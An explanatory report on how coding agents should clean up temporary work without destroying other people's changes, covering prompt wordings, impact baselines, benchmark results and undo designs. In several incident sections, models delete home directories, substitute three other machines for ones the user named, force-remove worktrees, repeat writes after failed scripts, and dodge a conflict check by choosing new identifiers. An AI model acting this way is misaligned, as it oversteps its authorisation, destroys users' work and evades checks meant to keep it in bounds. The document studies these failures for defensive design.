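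That copy and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* both still include the order to stop immediately. The prompt in that guide also tells the agent to make reasonable assumptions and not to end its turn with clarifications "unless truly blocked". A colleague's new file elsewhere in the folder doesn't block the agent's work, so the agent has one instruction to continue and another to stop. OpenAI optimised the prompt on internal tests that included "bias for action", and concedes that more clarification may be desirable in actual use.

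Two further prompts resolve this conflict by limiting when the agent must stop. *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, an anonymous and undated page, shows them side by side. Under the older prompt, the agent stops only if unexpected changes directly conflict with its task. Under the newer one, the agent assumes that the changes came from the user or from generated output, works with them if they affect the task, and asks only if they make the task impossible. Much of the text about worktrees matches prompts that OpenAI has published, but the page is poor evidence of when OpenAI changed the rules. The ban on reverting other people's changes is the same in every version.

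Under either of these prompts, the colleague's three changes would cause no interruptions. The disadvantage appears when somebody makes a mistake in a file the agent needs. Under the newer rule, the agent builds on the mistake unless the mistake makes the task impossible. Agents in SWE-Touch often failed because they kept the user's faulty code.

OpenAI's latest guides put more weight on whether an action is reversible. *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and offers sample prompts to make it work more independently. One sample in *Using GPT-6.2* allows the agent to stop and clarify only for a significant change in scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision the user has to make, or an irreversible or destructive action. Reversibility alone doesn't distinguish a colleague's uncommitted file from the agent's own untracked scratch file,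 because Git has no copy of either and deleting either one is irreversible. These samples are for developers building their own applications, and Codex's own prompt may differ.

Asking the user has also become less disruptive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a Codex user a question and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds with sensible assumptions where appropriate. When an agent doesn't know where a file came from, it should assume that somebody wants it.

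A team can lose all of these rules without noticing if it replaces the default instructions. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that Codex CLI comes with a prompt for each model but uses a different instruction file if the user's settings name one. A team that writes its own file therefore has to copy the worktree rules into it to keep them.

There is little evidence of how well the rules work on their own. The forum post *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create* dates from October 2025, just after OpenAI published the ban on reverting, but the user may have been running a different model or prompt. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to revert user edits, which suggests the company didn't think a written rule was enough.

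### Temporary files and unfamiliar files

Anthropic says its models sometimes create files, especially Python scripts, as a scratchpad, and that this can improve their work. For people who want fewer leftover files, it offers a sample instruction that begins "If you create any temporary new files, scripts, or helper files for iteration" and tells the agent to remove them at the end of the task.

The word "temporary" is important because an agent told to "delete the files you created" could obey by deleting the work it had just finished, such as a new module the user asked for. Anthropic avoids this problem by limiting its sample instruction to temporary files created for iteration. The sample doesn't cover temporary lines in existing files, such as a `print` statement the agent added while debugging.

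Anthropic's instruction about unfamiliar files comes from a different sample, which it wrote because Claude Opus 4.6 might otherwise take actions that are hard to reverse. When the agent meets an obstacle, it should not use a destructive action as a shortcut, for example by discarding "unfamiliar files that may be in-progress work". The rule is suitably cautious because the agent doesn't need proof that anyone wants the file. But familiarity doesn't show who wrote a file. An agent may know a colleague's file well because it read it an hour ago, and may no longer recognise a script that it wrote itself early in a long session. The rule is also about obstacles, so an agent that reads its instructions literally might not apply it during a final cleanup to a colleague's notes that aren't in anyone's way.

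The two samples also conflict. One tells the agent to remove its scratch files, while the one about hard-to-reverse actions lists deleting files among the operations that need the user's confirmation. A sensible agent would treat the cleanup instruction as permission, but the prompt writer can add that the agent doesn't need to ask before deleting these files.

For a newer model, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes a sample instruction that treats cleanup the task didn't call for as "a suggestion to make at the end, not a change to make". An agent following it would mention a colleague's commented-out code and leave it in place. Another sample tells the agent not to fix or extend things the task doesn't mention and says that scratch scripts "need not be kept", which permits deletion without requiring it. Anthropic reports that the second sample substantially reduced unrequested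 additions and committed test code, with no measurable change in task success. It gives no figures, and the result concerns agents that add too much, not agents that delete other people's work.

Other developers have written shorter rules. *Leaked Prompts*, which the code editor company Zed publishes itself, includes a prompt that forbids the agent to "overwrite, remove, or revert" other people's changes without an explicit request. Including "overwrite" improves on OpenAI's ban, because an agent can destroy a colleague's lines by saving an outdated copy of a file without intending to revert anything. A prompt for the OpenCode agent, stored in a Dart programming language repository, lets the agent revert its own changes only if they caused an error or the user asked. This keeps the agent from undoing its finished work, but read strictly, it also keeps the agent from deleting its scratch files.

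### The baseline behind each wording

An instruction to delete the agent's own temporary files approximates the inaction baseline and calls for the desirable kind of offsetting. The agent only needs to know which files it made, so it doesn't have to simulate what its colleagues would otherwise have done.

Telling an agent to delete only the temporary files it created differs in two cases from using an inaction baseline, which compares the workspace with how it would be if the agent had done nothing. Running a test suite can create a cache folder that the agent may not regard as a file it created. The baseline counts the folder because it wouldn't exist without the agent, but an agent following the instruction may leave it behind. The instruction is better when a colleague edits something in reaction to the agent's work. The baseline rewards the agent for reverting that edit, whereas an agent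 that deletes only its own temporary files leaves it alone.

A ban on reverting other people's changes is closer to the stepwise inaction baseline. That baseline protects the colleague's files, but it also protects scratch files, because any file becomes part of the reference state once it exists. With a plain file count, the agent's penalty is 4 if it leaves the four scratch files in place and 8 if it deletes them. The written ban gives the agent no reason to clean up either, but unlike the penalty it doesn't discourage cleanup, so it is easy to combine with an instruction to delete temporary files.

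### Judging each write by whether the user authorised it

A third approach needs no reference state for deciding what counts as damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, from October 2026, takes this approach in SABench, its benchmark of e-mail, calendar and ticket tasks. It defines collateral damage as

CD(τ) = W(τ) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

Here τ is the record of a run and W(τ) is the set of successful writes in it. A_explicit contains the writes that the user authorised. A_implicit contains a small set of permitted bookkeeping writes, such as marking an e-mail as read if the agent also replies to it. The backslash means "without", so the collateral damage is the set of writes left after removing the permitted ones. A program separately replays the writes on the initial state and checks whether the result meets the goal conditions, G.

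In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a slow service, and an internal ticket about the same problem is open. Four of the eleven models met the goal but also commented on the ticket without authorisation, which counted as collateral damage. The researchers built 201 such tasks from 47 templates, combining four kinds of trap with four kinds of situation. When the target had related items, such as other meetings in a series or a ticket in another program, 21% to 22% of runs contained an unauthorised write, compared with 9% to 11% for the other tasks.

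A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised writes. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and made unauthorised writes in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% and made unauthorised writes in 23.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised writes, at 5.5%, but asked the most unnecessary questions, on 17.3% of the tasks with clear instructions.

The system prompt told every model to ask a question if the request was ambiguous, but the models broke that rule in more than a third of the ambiguous runs. The researchers then tried two stronger system prompts with three models on 115 tasks. The first told the agent to stop and ask before any write that would reach outsiders or affect something the user hadn't named. It reduced the share of runs with unauthorised writes from 18–25% to 5–12%, but it also reduced the share that met the goal by 13 to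 17 percentage points. The second told the agent to list its intended writes before making them. It reduced the share that met the goal by only 2 to 7 points, but its effect on unauthorised writes was statistically significant for just one model.

The stricter prompt reduced task completion by more than those averages suggest. Ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions and count as met automatically, so the whole loss falls on the 70 clear tasks. For GPT-5.4, the loss is 19 of the 70, or 27%. A run ends when the agent gives its final response, so some of these failures are probably cases where the agent asked a question that a real user would have answered in a few seconds. In practice, much of the loss would be interruptions for the user rather than unfinished work.

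These figures don't transfer directly to a code folder. The researchers leave coding agents to future work. Covering them would require permissions for particular files and a way to extract writes from diffs. People also disagree about what a request authorises. Three people judged 106 of the writes and reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times.

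Separating G from A is still useful for writing instructions. In the forty-file folder, A would contain edits to the three requested files and the creation and deletion of the agent's own scratch files. A doesn't reward the agent for cleaning up, so G has to include the removal of those scratch files. A complete instruction needs both a goal, such as "restore the original state", and a limit on how to reach it, such as "never revert what you did not change".

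### Five wordings and forty files

The table shows how five wordings apply to the forty-file folder, assuming the agent follows each one literally, keeps the three requested edits and knows which changes are its own. The four changes by people are the colleague's three and the user's earlier edit.

| Wording | Closest baseline | Scratch files left (of 4) | People's changes lost (of 4) | Questions to the user |
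|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the original state | Starting state | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Leave the worktree clean | Last commit | 0 | 4 if the agent discards them, 0 if it commits them | 0 |
| Remove only the files you created | Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never revert what you did not change | Stepwise inaction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| List leftovers and ask | None, since the user decides | 4 until the user answers | 0 unless the user approves a mistake | 1 |

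Both wordings that specify a final state put people's work at risk, and "restore the original state" protects only the user's earlier edit. An agent that makes the worktree clean by committing everything doesn't lose any work, but it commits two people's unfinished changes under its own name.

"Remove only the files you created" has the best row in the table, mainly because the example suits it. If the agent had left a debugging line in an existing file, the wording wouldn't cover it. That result also depends on the agent knowing which files it created. An agent that mistakes the colleague's new script for its own will delete it and believe it has followed the instruction.

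The same mistake does less harm under "Never revert what you did not change", because the agent has no instruction to delete anything. The agent only leaves behind four stray files, which the user can remove in a minute.

Asking before deleting protects people's work only if the user reads the question. If the agent copies its list from `git status` and leaves out the requested edits, the user will see eight paths, four of which are other people's work. A busy user who replies "yes, delete them" loses all of that work. It is safer for the agent to list only the four files it believes it made, and to list any doubtful ones separately.

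Suppose that deleting a colleague's file would waste four hours of work and answering a question takes one minute. Asking is then better than deleting whenever the chance that the file belongs to someone else is above 1 in 240. Leaving the file in place and mentioning it at the end disrupts work even less, because nobody has to wait and the user can delete it at any time. Questions are therefore most useful when the agent can't finish its task without touching someone else's work.

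### A recommended wording

The following instruction combines a cleanup goal with a limit on what the agent may touch. It is based on reasoning, and nobody has tested it.

> Other people may be editing this folder while you work. When you finish, delete the temporary files you created for your own use. Delete them by name, and don't ask first. Remove any debugging lines you added, and edit only those lines. Keep the work I asked for. Do not overwrite, remove or revert anything else, even if it looks like a mistake. If you are not sure that you made something, leave it and list it in your final message. Change someone else's work only if you cannot finish otherwise, and ask me first.

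- "Other people may be editing this folder" gives the agent an innocent explanation for changes it doesn't recognise. Without it, the agent may conclude that one of its own commands went wrong.
- "Temporary files that you created for your own use" limits deletion by author and by purpose, so the agent doesn't also delete a new file that the user requested.
- "By name" rules out commands such as `git clean`, which delete every untracked file in a folder whoever made it. "Don't ask first" settles the conflict with any general rule that deletions need approval.
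- "Editing only those lines" is for files that several people have changed. Restoring the whole file would remove a colleague's lines along with the agent's.
- "Keep the work I asked for" prevents harmful offsetting. It may seem unnecessary, but it costs six words and some models read instructions literally.
- "Do not overwrite, remove or revert anything else" follows Zed's rule, which also covers accidental overwriting. It leaves out the exception for explicit requests, because a vague cleanup instruction elsewhere in the prompt might look like such a request. "Even if it looks like a mistake" is there because a half-finished edit often does.
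- "Leave it and list it" accepts some clutter in exchange for not losing work. A stray file is easy to delete later, but Git can't recover an uncommitted file once the agent has deleted it.
- The last sentence limits questions to real conflicts, much as the later Codex prompts do. If the agent will run overnight with nobody to answer, it should instead finish whatever doesn't depend on the conflict and report the rest.

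In the forty-file folder, an agent that follows this instruction and knows which changes are its own leaves no scratch files, destroys nobody's work and asks no questions. If it is unsure about one of its scripts, it leaves that one file in place and explains why in its final message.

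## How can an agent tell which changes are its own?

The instruction "Delete the temporary files you created" protects other people's work only if the agent knows which files it created. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, includes a case in which a user gave almost exactly this instruction and the agent deleted all of the project's code.

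The researchers count this among 50 reports in which the model acted on more than the user had asked for. The report doesn't explain what went wrong, but an agent can run a command on the wrong folder, miss what a command did, or lose track of something it did an hour ago. Its work can also become so mixed with a colleague's that neither of them can remove one part without losing the other.

### The wrong folder

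In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave the most common cause in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The model tried to define a temporary directory by overriding `HOME`, the variable that holds the path to the user's home directory. It then deleted the real home directory, where people keep their documents, settings and projects.

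Sottiaux doesn't give the commands, but here is one way this could happen. Suppose an agent sets `HOME` to a new folder, `/tmp/test-home`, so that a program it is testing will write its settings there. After the test it runs `rm -rf "$HOME"`. This deletes the right folder if both commands run in the same shell session, because `HOME` is still set to the temporary path. In a new session, `HOME` has its usual value again, so the same command deletes everything in the user's real home folder.

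A better choice of baseline would not have prevented this. The home directory existed when the agent started and would still have existed if the agent had done nothing, so its loss counts as damage under every baseline. Telling the agent to clean up only its own changes would not have helped either, because it was apparently trying to delete a temporary folder of its own. Telling it to leave anything it was unsure about would also have made no difference, because it seems to have had no doubt.

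The instruction recommended in the previous section tells the agent to delete its files by name, but a shell can read a name as referring to something else. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code had accidentally created a directory called `~`. The agent correctly identified the directory as its own and was right to remove it. But a shell reads an unquoted `~` as shorthand for the home directory, so `rm -rf ~` targeted the home directory instead. The command `rm -rf "./~"` would have removed the stray directory. Deleting by full path is therefore safer than deleting by name, and it is safer still if the agent lists a folder's contents first, because files such as the user's tax returns would show that it is the wrong folder.

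Models from other companies make the same mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 deleted the directory after a variable collision, in which one variable name served two purposes.

The Codex deletions mostly happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky actions. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux called them extremely rare and promised a revised developer message and more safeguards in the software around the model. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's summary of press reports, by August Codex was checking the target of every deletion command before running it. This check works however the user words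 the cleanup instruction.

### Three other machines

The GPT-5.6 system card describes an earlier case from OpenAI's own offices. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which the user identified by name. The model looked for them in one namespace, a section of the system in which each name is unique, and didn't find them. Without asking, it picked three other machines, killed the processes running on them and force-removed worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

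The user had named the targets, so a clearer baseline would have added nothing. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding work to a mix of overeagerness and permissive reading, in which the model assumes it may do anything not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. If that happened here, the model took permission to delete three particular machines as permission to delete any three. An instruction such as "If you can't find something I named, stop and tell me" might have helped.

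The agent may also have overridden a safeguard. Git won't remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes unless the command includes a force option. OpenAI's summary doesn't include the commands, but "force-removed" suggests the agent either used this option or deleted the folders without Git.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 by having both continue records of real work inside the company. The newer model more often did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although the rates remained low. OpenAI also observed that system prompts emphasising persistence can make such behaviour more pronounced. An instruction like "keep going until the folder is clean" may therefore make a substitution like this one more likely.

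### Effects the agent doesn't see

Even with the right target, an agent may not know everything a shell command did, because its effects often aren't clear from its text. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42% of the reports of actual or demonstrated harm involved files outside the project, such as system files and the user's other documents. Running `git status` in the project would not list changes to those files.

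One study tested whether agents notice hidden effects, using 11 small projects, each with 10 to 41 lines of code and a routine command that secretly did damage. In one, a cleanup script also deleted the README file and backup copies. Some of the scripts were easy to read, while others passed the work through several layers or hid it in a compiled program. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten projects. In the eleventh, it took the compiled program apart and asked the user before continuing.

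The researchers then showed the same agent which files each command had created, modified or deleted, and gave it a way to return to an earlier state. In eight projects, the agent now noticed the damage and undid it without being told to look for it. In the other three, it saw the changes but accepted them. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent assumed the deletion was a normal part of deployment.

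This suggests that agents miss such effects mainly because they lack information. The evidence is limited because the researchers added the list and the means of undoing changes together, and because they deliberately set up the projects with side effects that are rare in practice, such as an ordinary command deleting a README.

Instructions to clean up only the agent's own changes don't handle this kind of damage well. The agent caused the README's loss by running the script. But an instruction to delete leftover files doesn't cover a missing one, and the agent has unknowingly broken the rule against removing anything else.

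An agent can find many of its own changes by listing the files before and after any command it doesn't fully understand. A colleague probably won't have changed anything during a twenty-second command, but a comparison with the files as they were at the start of the task would also pick up the colleague's afternoon of work.

### Work left over from a failed script

An agent can also lose track of changes it made itself. Many agents perform several actions by writing and running a short program. If the program fails partway through, the earlier actions have already taken effect, but the agent may receive only an error message. It then usually rewrites the program and runs it again.

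In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often this does harm, using recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated apps, including a shop. In 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 programs that had failed after at least one command to write data. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent issued the same write commands again.

Repeating a command isn't always harmful, so the researchers took a random sample of 200 failures, 100 from models released before 2025 and 100 from later ones. They replayed each run and saved the databases before the failed program, after it and at the end. In 145 cases, the databases showed that part of the program had taken effect. The researchers could tell in 143 of those whether the agent had then changed anything in a way the task didn't allow, and in 30 it had.

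The older models account for 1,403 of the 1,917 failures from which the sample came, but for only half of the sample. Trofimov and Novikov corrected for this by weighting the two halves:

(1,403 × 0.18 + 514 × 0.12) / (1,403 × 0.61 + 514 × 0.82) ≈ 0.246

An estimated 24.6% of recoveries did harm, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. This is the estimated number of harmful recoveries divided by the estimated number of confirmed cases with a clear outcome. Harmful recoveries made up 18 of the 100 older cases sampled and 12 of the 100 newer ones, while 61 of the older cases and 82 of the newer ones were confirmed and had a clear outcome.

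Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an effect that had already happened. In one task, an agent created copies of the same address under new names. Six made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for, and four deleted data. In three cases, the agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run. It may have mistaken the contents for leftovers from its own failed program, although the study doesn't establish why. None of the 30 agents had repaired the harm by the end of its run.

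The exact percentage is weak evidence about current models. Only 9 of the 200 cases involve models from 2026. The rate was 29.5% for the older models and 14.6% for the newer group. One small open model, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for more than half of the confirmed cases with a clear outcome, and nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping app. The researchers also don't claim that the failed program caused all of the harm, since an agent can order the wrong product because it planned badly. But nobody provoked these failures, so the study is good evidence that agents lose track of their own completed work in normal operation.

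A small pilot suggests that asking an agent to label its work is not a reliable solution. In 17 cases, gpt-oss-20b had to give each operation an identifier so that the software could recognise a repeat and return the earlier result. Harm didn't detectably decrease, because the model tended to use a new identifier when it repeated an operation. In one version of the test, the software reported a conflict with completed work three times, and each time the model avoided the conflict by choosing another identifier.

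The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the software had recognised repeats by their content. This method could have caught all of the harmful writes in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have flagged writes that the task required, for example when an agent had emptied a cart and needed to add the same product again.

The same thing can happen in the forty-file folder. Suppose the agent's first script creates two scratch files and then fails. The agent rewrites the script with different file names, and the new version works and creates two more. At the end, the agent deletes only the second pair. If it finds the first pair in `git status`, those files look as unfamiliar to it as the colleague's new file. Under the recommended instruction, the agent would leave all three files and list them for the user, which is the best it can do without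 knowing more.

### When one person's fix depends on the agent's change

A complete record of who did what would solve most of these problems, but it would not be enough when somebody has built on the agent's work.

Suppose a shop's program stores prices in euros. An agent looking for a rounding error temporarily changes the code that loads prices, multiplying each one by 100 to work in cents. A colleague prints an invoice, sees that a €25 lamp is listed at €2,500, and changes the invoice code to divide prices by 100. The agent then finds the error, fixes it and removes its temporary change, as instructed.

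| Agent's temporary change | Colleague's correction | Price on the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | €25.00 |
| Present | Absent | €2,500.00 |
| Present | Present | €25.00 |
| Absent | Present | €0.25 |

The last row shows the result of the cleanup. The agent removed only its own line and left the colleague's in place, and the shop now sells lamps for 25 cents. Git can remove one edit without reporting a conflict because the two are on different lines.

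Let P(a, c) be the price on the invoice, where a is 1 if the agent's change is present and 0 if it isn't, and c does the same for the colleague's correction. The agent can subtract its own contribution only if that contribution is the same with and without the correction:

P(1, 1) − P(0, 1) = P(1, 0) − P(0, 0)

In this case, the left side is 25 − 0.25 = €24.75 and the right side is 2,500 − 25 = €2,475. The agent's change has no fixed effect that the agent could remove without altering the colleague's work.

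The program works with both edits or with neither. Removing both gives the cleaner code and matches the inaction baseline, as it did when the colleague edited a file to match a renamed function. But it also deletes the colleague's work, so the colleague should decide. Until then, the agent should leave both edits in place and explain the connection in its final message. To notice the connection, it should run the project's tests again after cleaning up, though this works only if one of them checks an invoice.

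People can also come to depend on an agent's file without editing it. Suppose the agent saves a small extract of the sales data as `sample.csv` to test its code, and a colleague writes a chart script that reads the extract. Because the agent created the file for its own use, it follows the recommended instruction and deletes it, which breaks the chart. The agent correctly identified the file as its own but didn't know that someone else had started using it.

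Before deleting a scratch file, an agent can search the other files in the folder for its name. This quick search would find the chart script, but it would miss a script that reads every `.csv` file in the folder, or a colleague who has the extract open in a spreadsheet. Trofimov and Novikov mention a system called DART that checks whether undoing a step is still valid for later work that depends on it, but nobody keeps a list of such dependencies for an ordinary folder. It is easier to keep scratch files in a separate, clearly labelled folder, where colleagues are less likely to start using them.

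### Subagents

Some agents hand parts of a task to subagents, each with its own instructions and record of the work. The main agent may get back only a short report. If the user has told it to delete "the files you created", it isn't clear whether "you" includes the subagents.

If an agent's own changes don't include those made by its subagents, the main agent may have nothing to delete, and each subagent has to treat the others' scratch files as somebody else's work. They can all follow the instruction and still leave the folder full of scratch files. If the main agent instead assumes that every unfamiliar file came from a subagent, it will delete any new file a colleague has added. It is better to have each subagent delete its own scratch files and report the full paths of any that remain.

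That still requires each subagent to clean up correctly. *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state after CLI exit*, a user's July 2026 post on Cursor's forum, describes a coding agent called OMP that started several workers in the same repository. One worker created a temporary folder and stored its path in `TMPDIR`, a variable that tells other programs where to put temporary files. It ran its tests and deleted the folder. Later commands failed because they were still looking for that folder, and within about 15 seconds the whole repository had disappeared.

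The user considers the worker's use of `TMPDIR` a bug in OMP, but suspects that settings left behind by Cursor also contributed. Cursor had been running in the same terminal 14 seconds before OMP started. The cause is still disputed. Even with timestamps to the second and a copy of the worker's commands, a person couldn't establish which program was responsible, and an agent that has only a subagent's summary has much less evidence.

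### Summaries of long sessions

An agent can lose the same information when it works alone. When a session becomes too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. In 28 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent broke an instruction that compaction had removed from its context. The paper separates these from 38 reports in which the agent ignored an instruction, because even a better model can't follow a rule it no longer has.

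They counted lost instructions, not lost records of changes. But if a summary can leave out a user's explicit rule, it can easily leave out the name of a scratch file. The agent may then still have the order to delete its own files but no record of which ones they are. This may be one reason GPT-5.5 often lost the user's work when OpenAI asked it to revert its own changes after long runs, although OpenAI hasn't published an explanation.

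As a simple precaution, an agent can keep a list on disk of its scratch files, adding each file's full path before creating it. The list survives compaction, and subagents can add to it. Because each entry comes before the file, the list also covers files from a script that later fails. It should be stored outside the project so that it doesn't become one more thing to clean up. The list will still miss changes the agent doesn't know it is making, such as when a test suite creates a cache folder or a cleanup script deletes a README.

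## Can version control and separate workspaces do the job instead?

A list of scratch files is useful only if the agent keeps it correctly, and software can keep better records. Git stores every committed version, many coding agents have an undo command, and an agent can work in its own copy of a project. These tools don't depend on how a model interprets "leave things as you found them". But an undo command's designers still had to choose which baseline it returns to and whose changes it removes.

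### Reset and revert

Suppose a settings file sets how many seconds a program waits for an answer and, many lines away, how often it retries. The file has three commits.

1. Commit A is the version from before the agent arrived, with a wait of 10 seconds and 3 retries.
2. In commit B, the agent raises the wait to 60 seconds for a test.
3. In commit C, a colleague raises the number of retries to 5.

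The user now wants the agent's test change removed. Git has two commands that would do it.

| | Wait | Retries | Commits on the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the undo | 60 | 5 | A, B, C |
| After `git reset --hard A` | 10 | 3 | A |
| After `git revert B` | 10 | 5 | A, B, C, D |

The reset moves the branch back to A and overwrites the files with A's version, so the colleague's change disappears along with the agent's. In this history, A is also how the agent found the file, so the reset uses the starting state as its baseline.

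The revert compares B with A to find what the agent changed, applies the opposite change to the current file, and records the result as a new commit, D. The file now reads as it would if the agent had never made commit B, which is close to the inaction baseline. There is no need to simulate a world without the agent, because Git stored the agent's contribution separately.

`git revert` and `git reset --hard` also differ when changes overlap. Suppose the colleague had found 60 seconds too short and changed the wait to 90 in commit C. Reverting B means changing 60 back to 10, but the line now contains 90, so Git stops with a conflict. According to the manual page for `git revert`, whoever ran the command can resolve the conflict and run `git revert --continue`, or run `git revert --abort` to return to the state before the revert. A hard reset to A would have set the wait to 10 without warning.

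A revert works only if the agent's change has its own commit. If the agent committed a colleague's edits together with its own, reverting that commit removes both. According to the manual, the worktree must also be clean first. In the folder of forty files, where nobody has committed anything, an agent would have to commit, stash or discard other people's edits before running the safer command.

Git's page on `git reset` describes a more careful mode, `--keep`, which aborts if a file it needs to change has uncommitted edits. This protects those edits, but the reset would still remove the colleague's commit C from the branch. Git records the old end of the branch as `ORIG_HEAD`, so the user could get C back.

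### How coding agents undo their work

Some coding agents restore the whole project. The `/restore` command in Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, returns every project file to a saved snapshot. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a similar design, in which the agent saves the complete state of the files to a hidden Git repository after each tool use. Docker's *Snapshots* describes a menu entry that returns the workspace to its "pre-agent state", or starting-state baseline.

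GitHub stated in its Copilot CLI documentation that rewinding to a snapshot reverted manual edits as well as Copilot's and deleted every file created since the snapshot, whatever its Git status. Such a rewind would erase the colleague's three changes in the forty-file folder.

GitHub has since moved to a narrower design. Copilot restores only the files it changed, so the command also works in folders without Git. It skips any file whose contents no longer match what it last wrote. An in-between version of the documentation listed both methods. Gemini CLI still has both, under similar names. Its `/restore` command returns all files to a snapshot, while `/rewind` undoes only edits the model made with its editing tools.

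To restore only its own changes, an agent program must be able to identify them, but some available methods miss some of those changes and others include changes made by someone else. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before its editing tools change it. According to Anthropic, it normally doesn't capture manual edits or edits from other sessions unless they affect the same files. It also doesn't track changes made by shell commands, and rewinding usually leaves subagents' edits in place. If a script had created the agent's four scratch files, they would still be there after a rewind.

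OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, takes a snapshot before and after each model step and records which files differ. OpenCode's *Snapshots* says that undo restores only those files. This method can detect changes a shell command made inside the folder. But if a colleague saves a file during a step, that file will also differ between the snapshots, so going by this description, undo would revert the colleague's edit.

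Aider, another coding agent, commits changes automatically. According to OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, a third-party reading of several agents' source code, Aider commits the user's uncommitted changes to the files under discussion before editing, then commits its own edits separately. Its undo command won't run if the latest commit isn't Aider's, if somebody has since edited one of the files, or if the commit has already gone to a shared server. Once these checks pass, nobody has built on the agent's commit, so a reset and a revert would give the same files. The drawback is that the user's half-finished work ends up in the project's history.

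The table shows what happens to a colleague's uncommitted edits under each design. The entry marked "probably" is an inference, because the documentation doesn't describe that case directly.

| Undo command | What it restores | Edit to a file the agent never changed | Later edit to a file the agent changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI `/restore`, Cline | All project files | Lost | Lost |
| Copilot CLI, earlier design | The whole workspace | Lost | Lost |
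| Copilot CLI, later design | Files that Copilot changed | Kept | Kept, because Copilot skips the file |
| Claude Code | Files that its editing tools changed | Kept | Probably lost |
| OpenCode | Files that changed during the agent's steps | Kept, unless saved during a step | Can be lost |
| Aider | Files in the agent's last commit | Kept | Kept, because the command refuses to run |

An undo feature can discard later edits by design. In the version of Codex that OpenOxide examined, an automated test checks that undo overwrites manual edits made after the agent's turn.

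### The OpenCode bug

An earlier version of OpenCode could undo a colleague's work in a folder where the agent wasn't even running. In January 2026 a developer reported the problem for version 1.1.13 in *Unrevert from subdirectory overwrites files in other directories with stale versions*. The report gives steps to reproduce it:

1. A project has two folders, `frontend` and `backend`. The user runs OpenCode in `backend`, asks for a change to `server.go`, and exits.
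2. Somebody updates `server.go` outside OpenCode and commits the new version.
3. The user runs OpenCode in `frontend` and asks for a change there.
4. The user clicks "Revert" and then "Undo Revert".
5. The old version of `server.go` is back in the `backend` folder.

In *reverting in a session can wipe out other files that have changed*, the same developer, ryanwyler (2026), traced the cause to a single hidden index of saved files that OpenCode kept for the whole project. Running OpenCode in `frontend` refreshed only that folder's entries, so the `backend` entries dated from the earlier session, which could be weeks old. "Undo Revert" then wrote every entry back to disk. This combined a current `frontend` with an outdated `backend`, a state the project may never have been in.

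Two code changes together caused this. On July 24, 2025, OpenCode began restoring all the files in an index, which was harmless while each session had its own index. On September 1, sessions began to share one index per project.

This is interference in the sense that Krakovna and colleagues use, but no language model decided to do it. The user had clicked two buttons, and no cleanup instruction would have made a difference. In the example, the user can recover the new version of `server.go` only because somebody had committed it.

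OpenCode's documentation doesn't mention the bug, so the evidence for it is the developer's report, which is stronger than the forum complaints about Codex and GPT-5.2 because it includes exact steps and identifies the responsible code. ryanwyler closed the proposed fix in February 2026, intending to resubmit it. The design OpenCode now documents would prevent this failure because it covers only the folder in which the session runs. OpenCode's *Undo* adds that the program does not restore an entire tree of files.

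The documentation confirms a narrower form of the problem, in which undoing overwrites the current contents of the affected files and redoing overwrites any edits people made to them after the undo. OpenCode blocks both commands while the agent is running, but it can't stop an external editor from saving a file in the meantime. The documentation recommends committing or backing up important work first.

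Cursor has had a related problem, in which undo deleted files instead of reverting them. The company confirmed in a forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Bug*, that it was tracking such cases. It said that for projects on a remote machine, old state from the agent's session leaked into the set of files that undo acted on.

### A separate copy for the agent

An agent can safely restore the starting state when nobody else can change its workspace. Git can provide such a workspace on an ordinary computer because it allows several worktrees for one repository, each with its own copy of the files. According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, the Codex app creates a worktree from a branch the user chooses and copies any uncommitted changes on that branch.

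In the forty-file case, the agent's copy would contain the user's earlier edit but not the colleague's three changes. The agent could reset the copy to its starting state or delete it without affecting anyone else's files.

With a separate workspace, the conflict arises when somebody brings the agent's work back. The Codex app offers two methods. "Overwrite" makes the destination match the agent's copy, including its commit history. "Apply" takes the changes made in the agent's copy since the last commit that both copies share and adds them to the destination. If a colleague has been working in the destination, "Overwrite" discards that work, much as a reset would, while "Apply" keeps it, much as a revert would.

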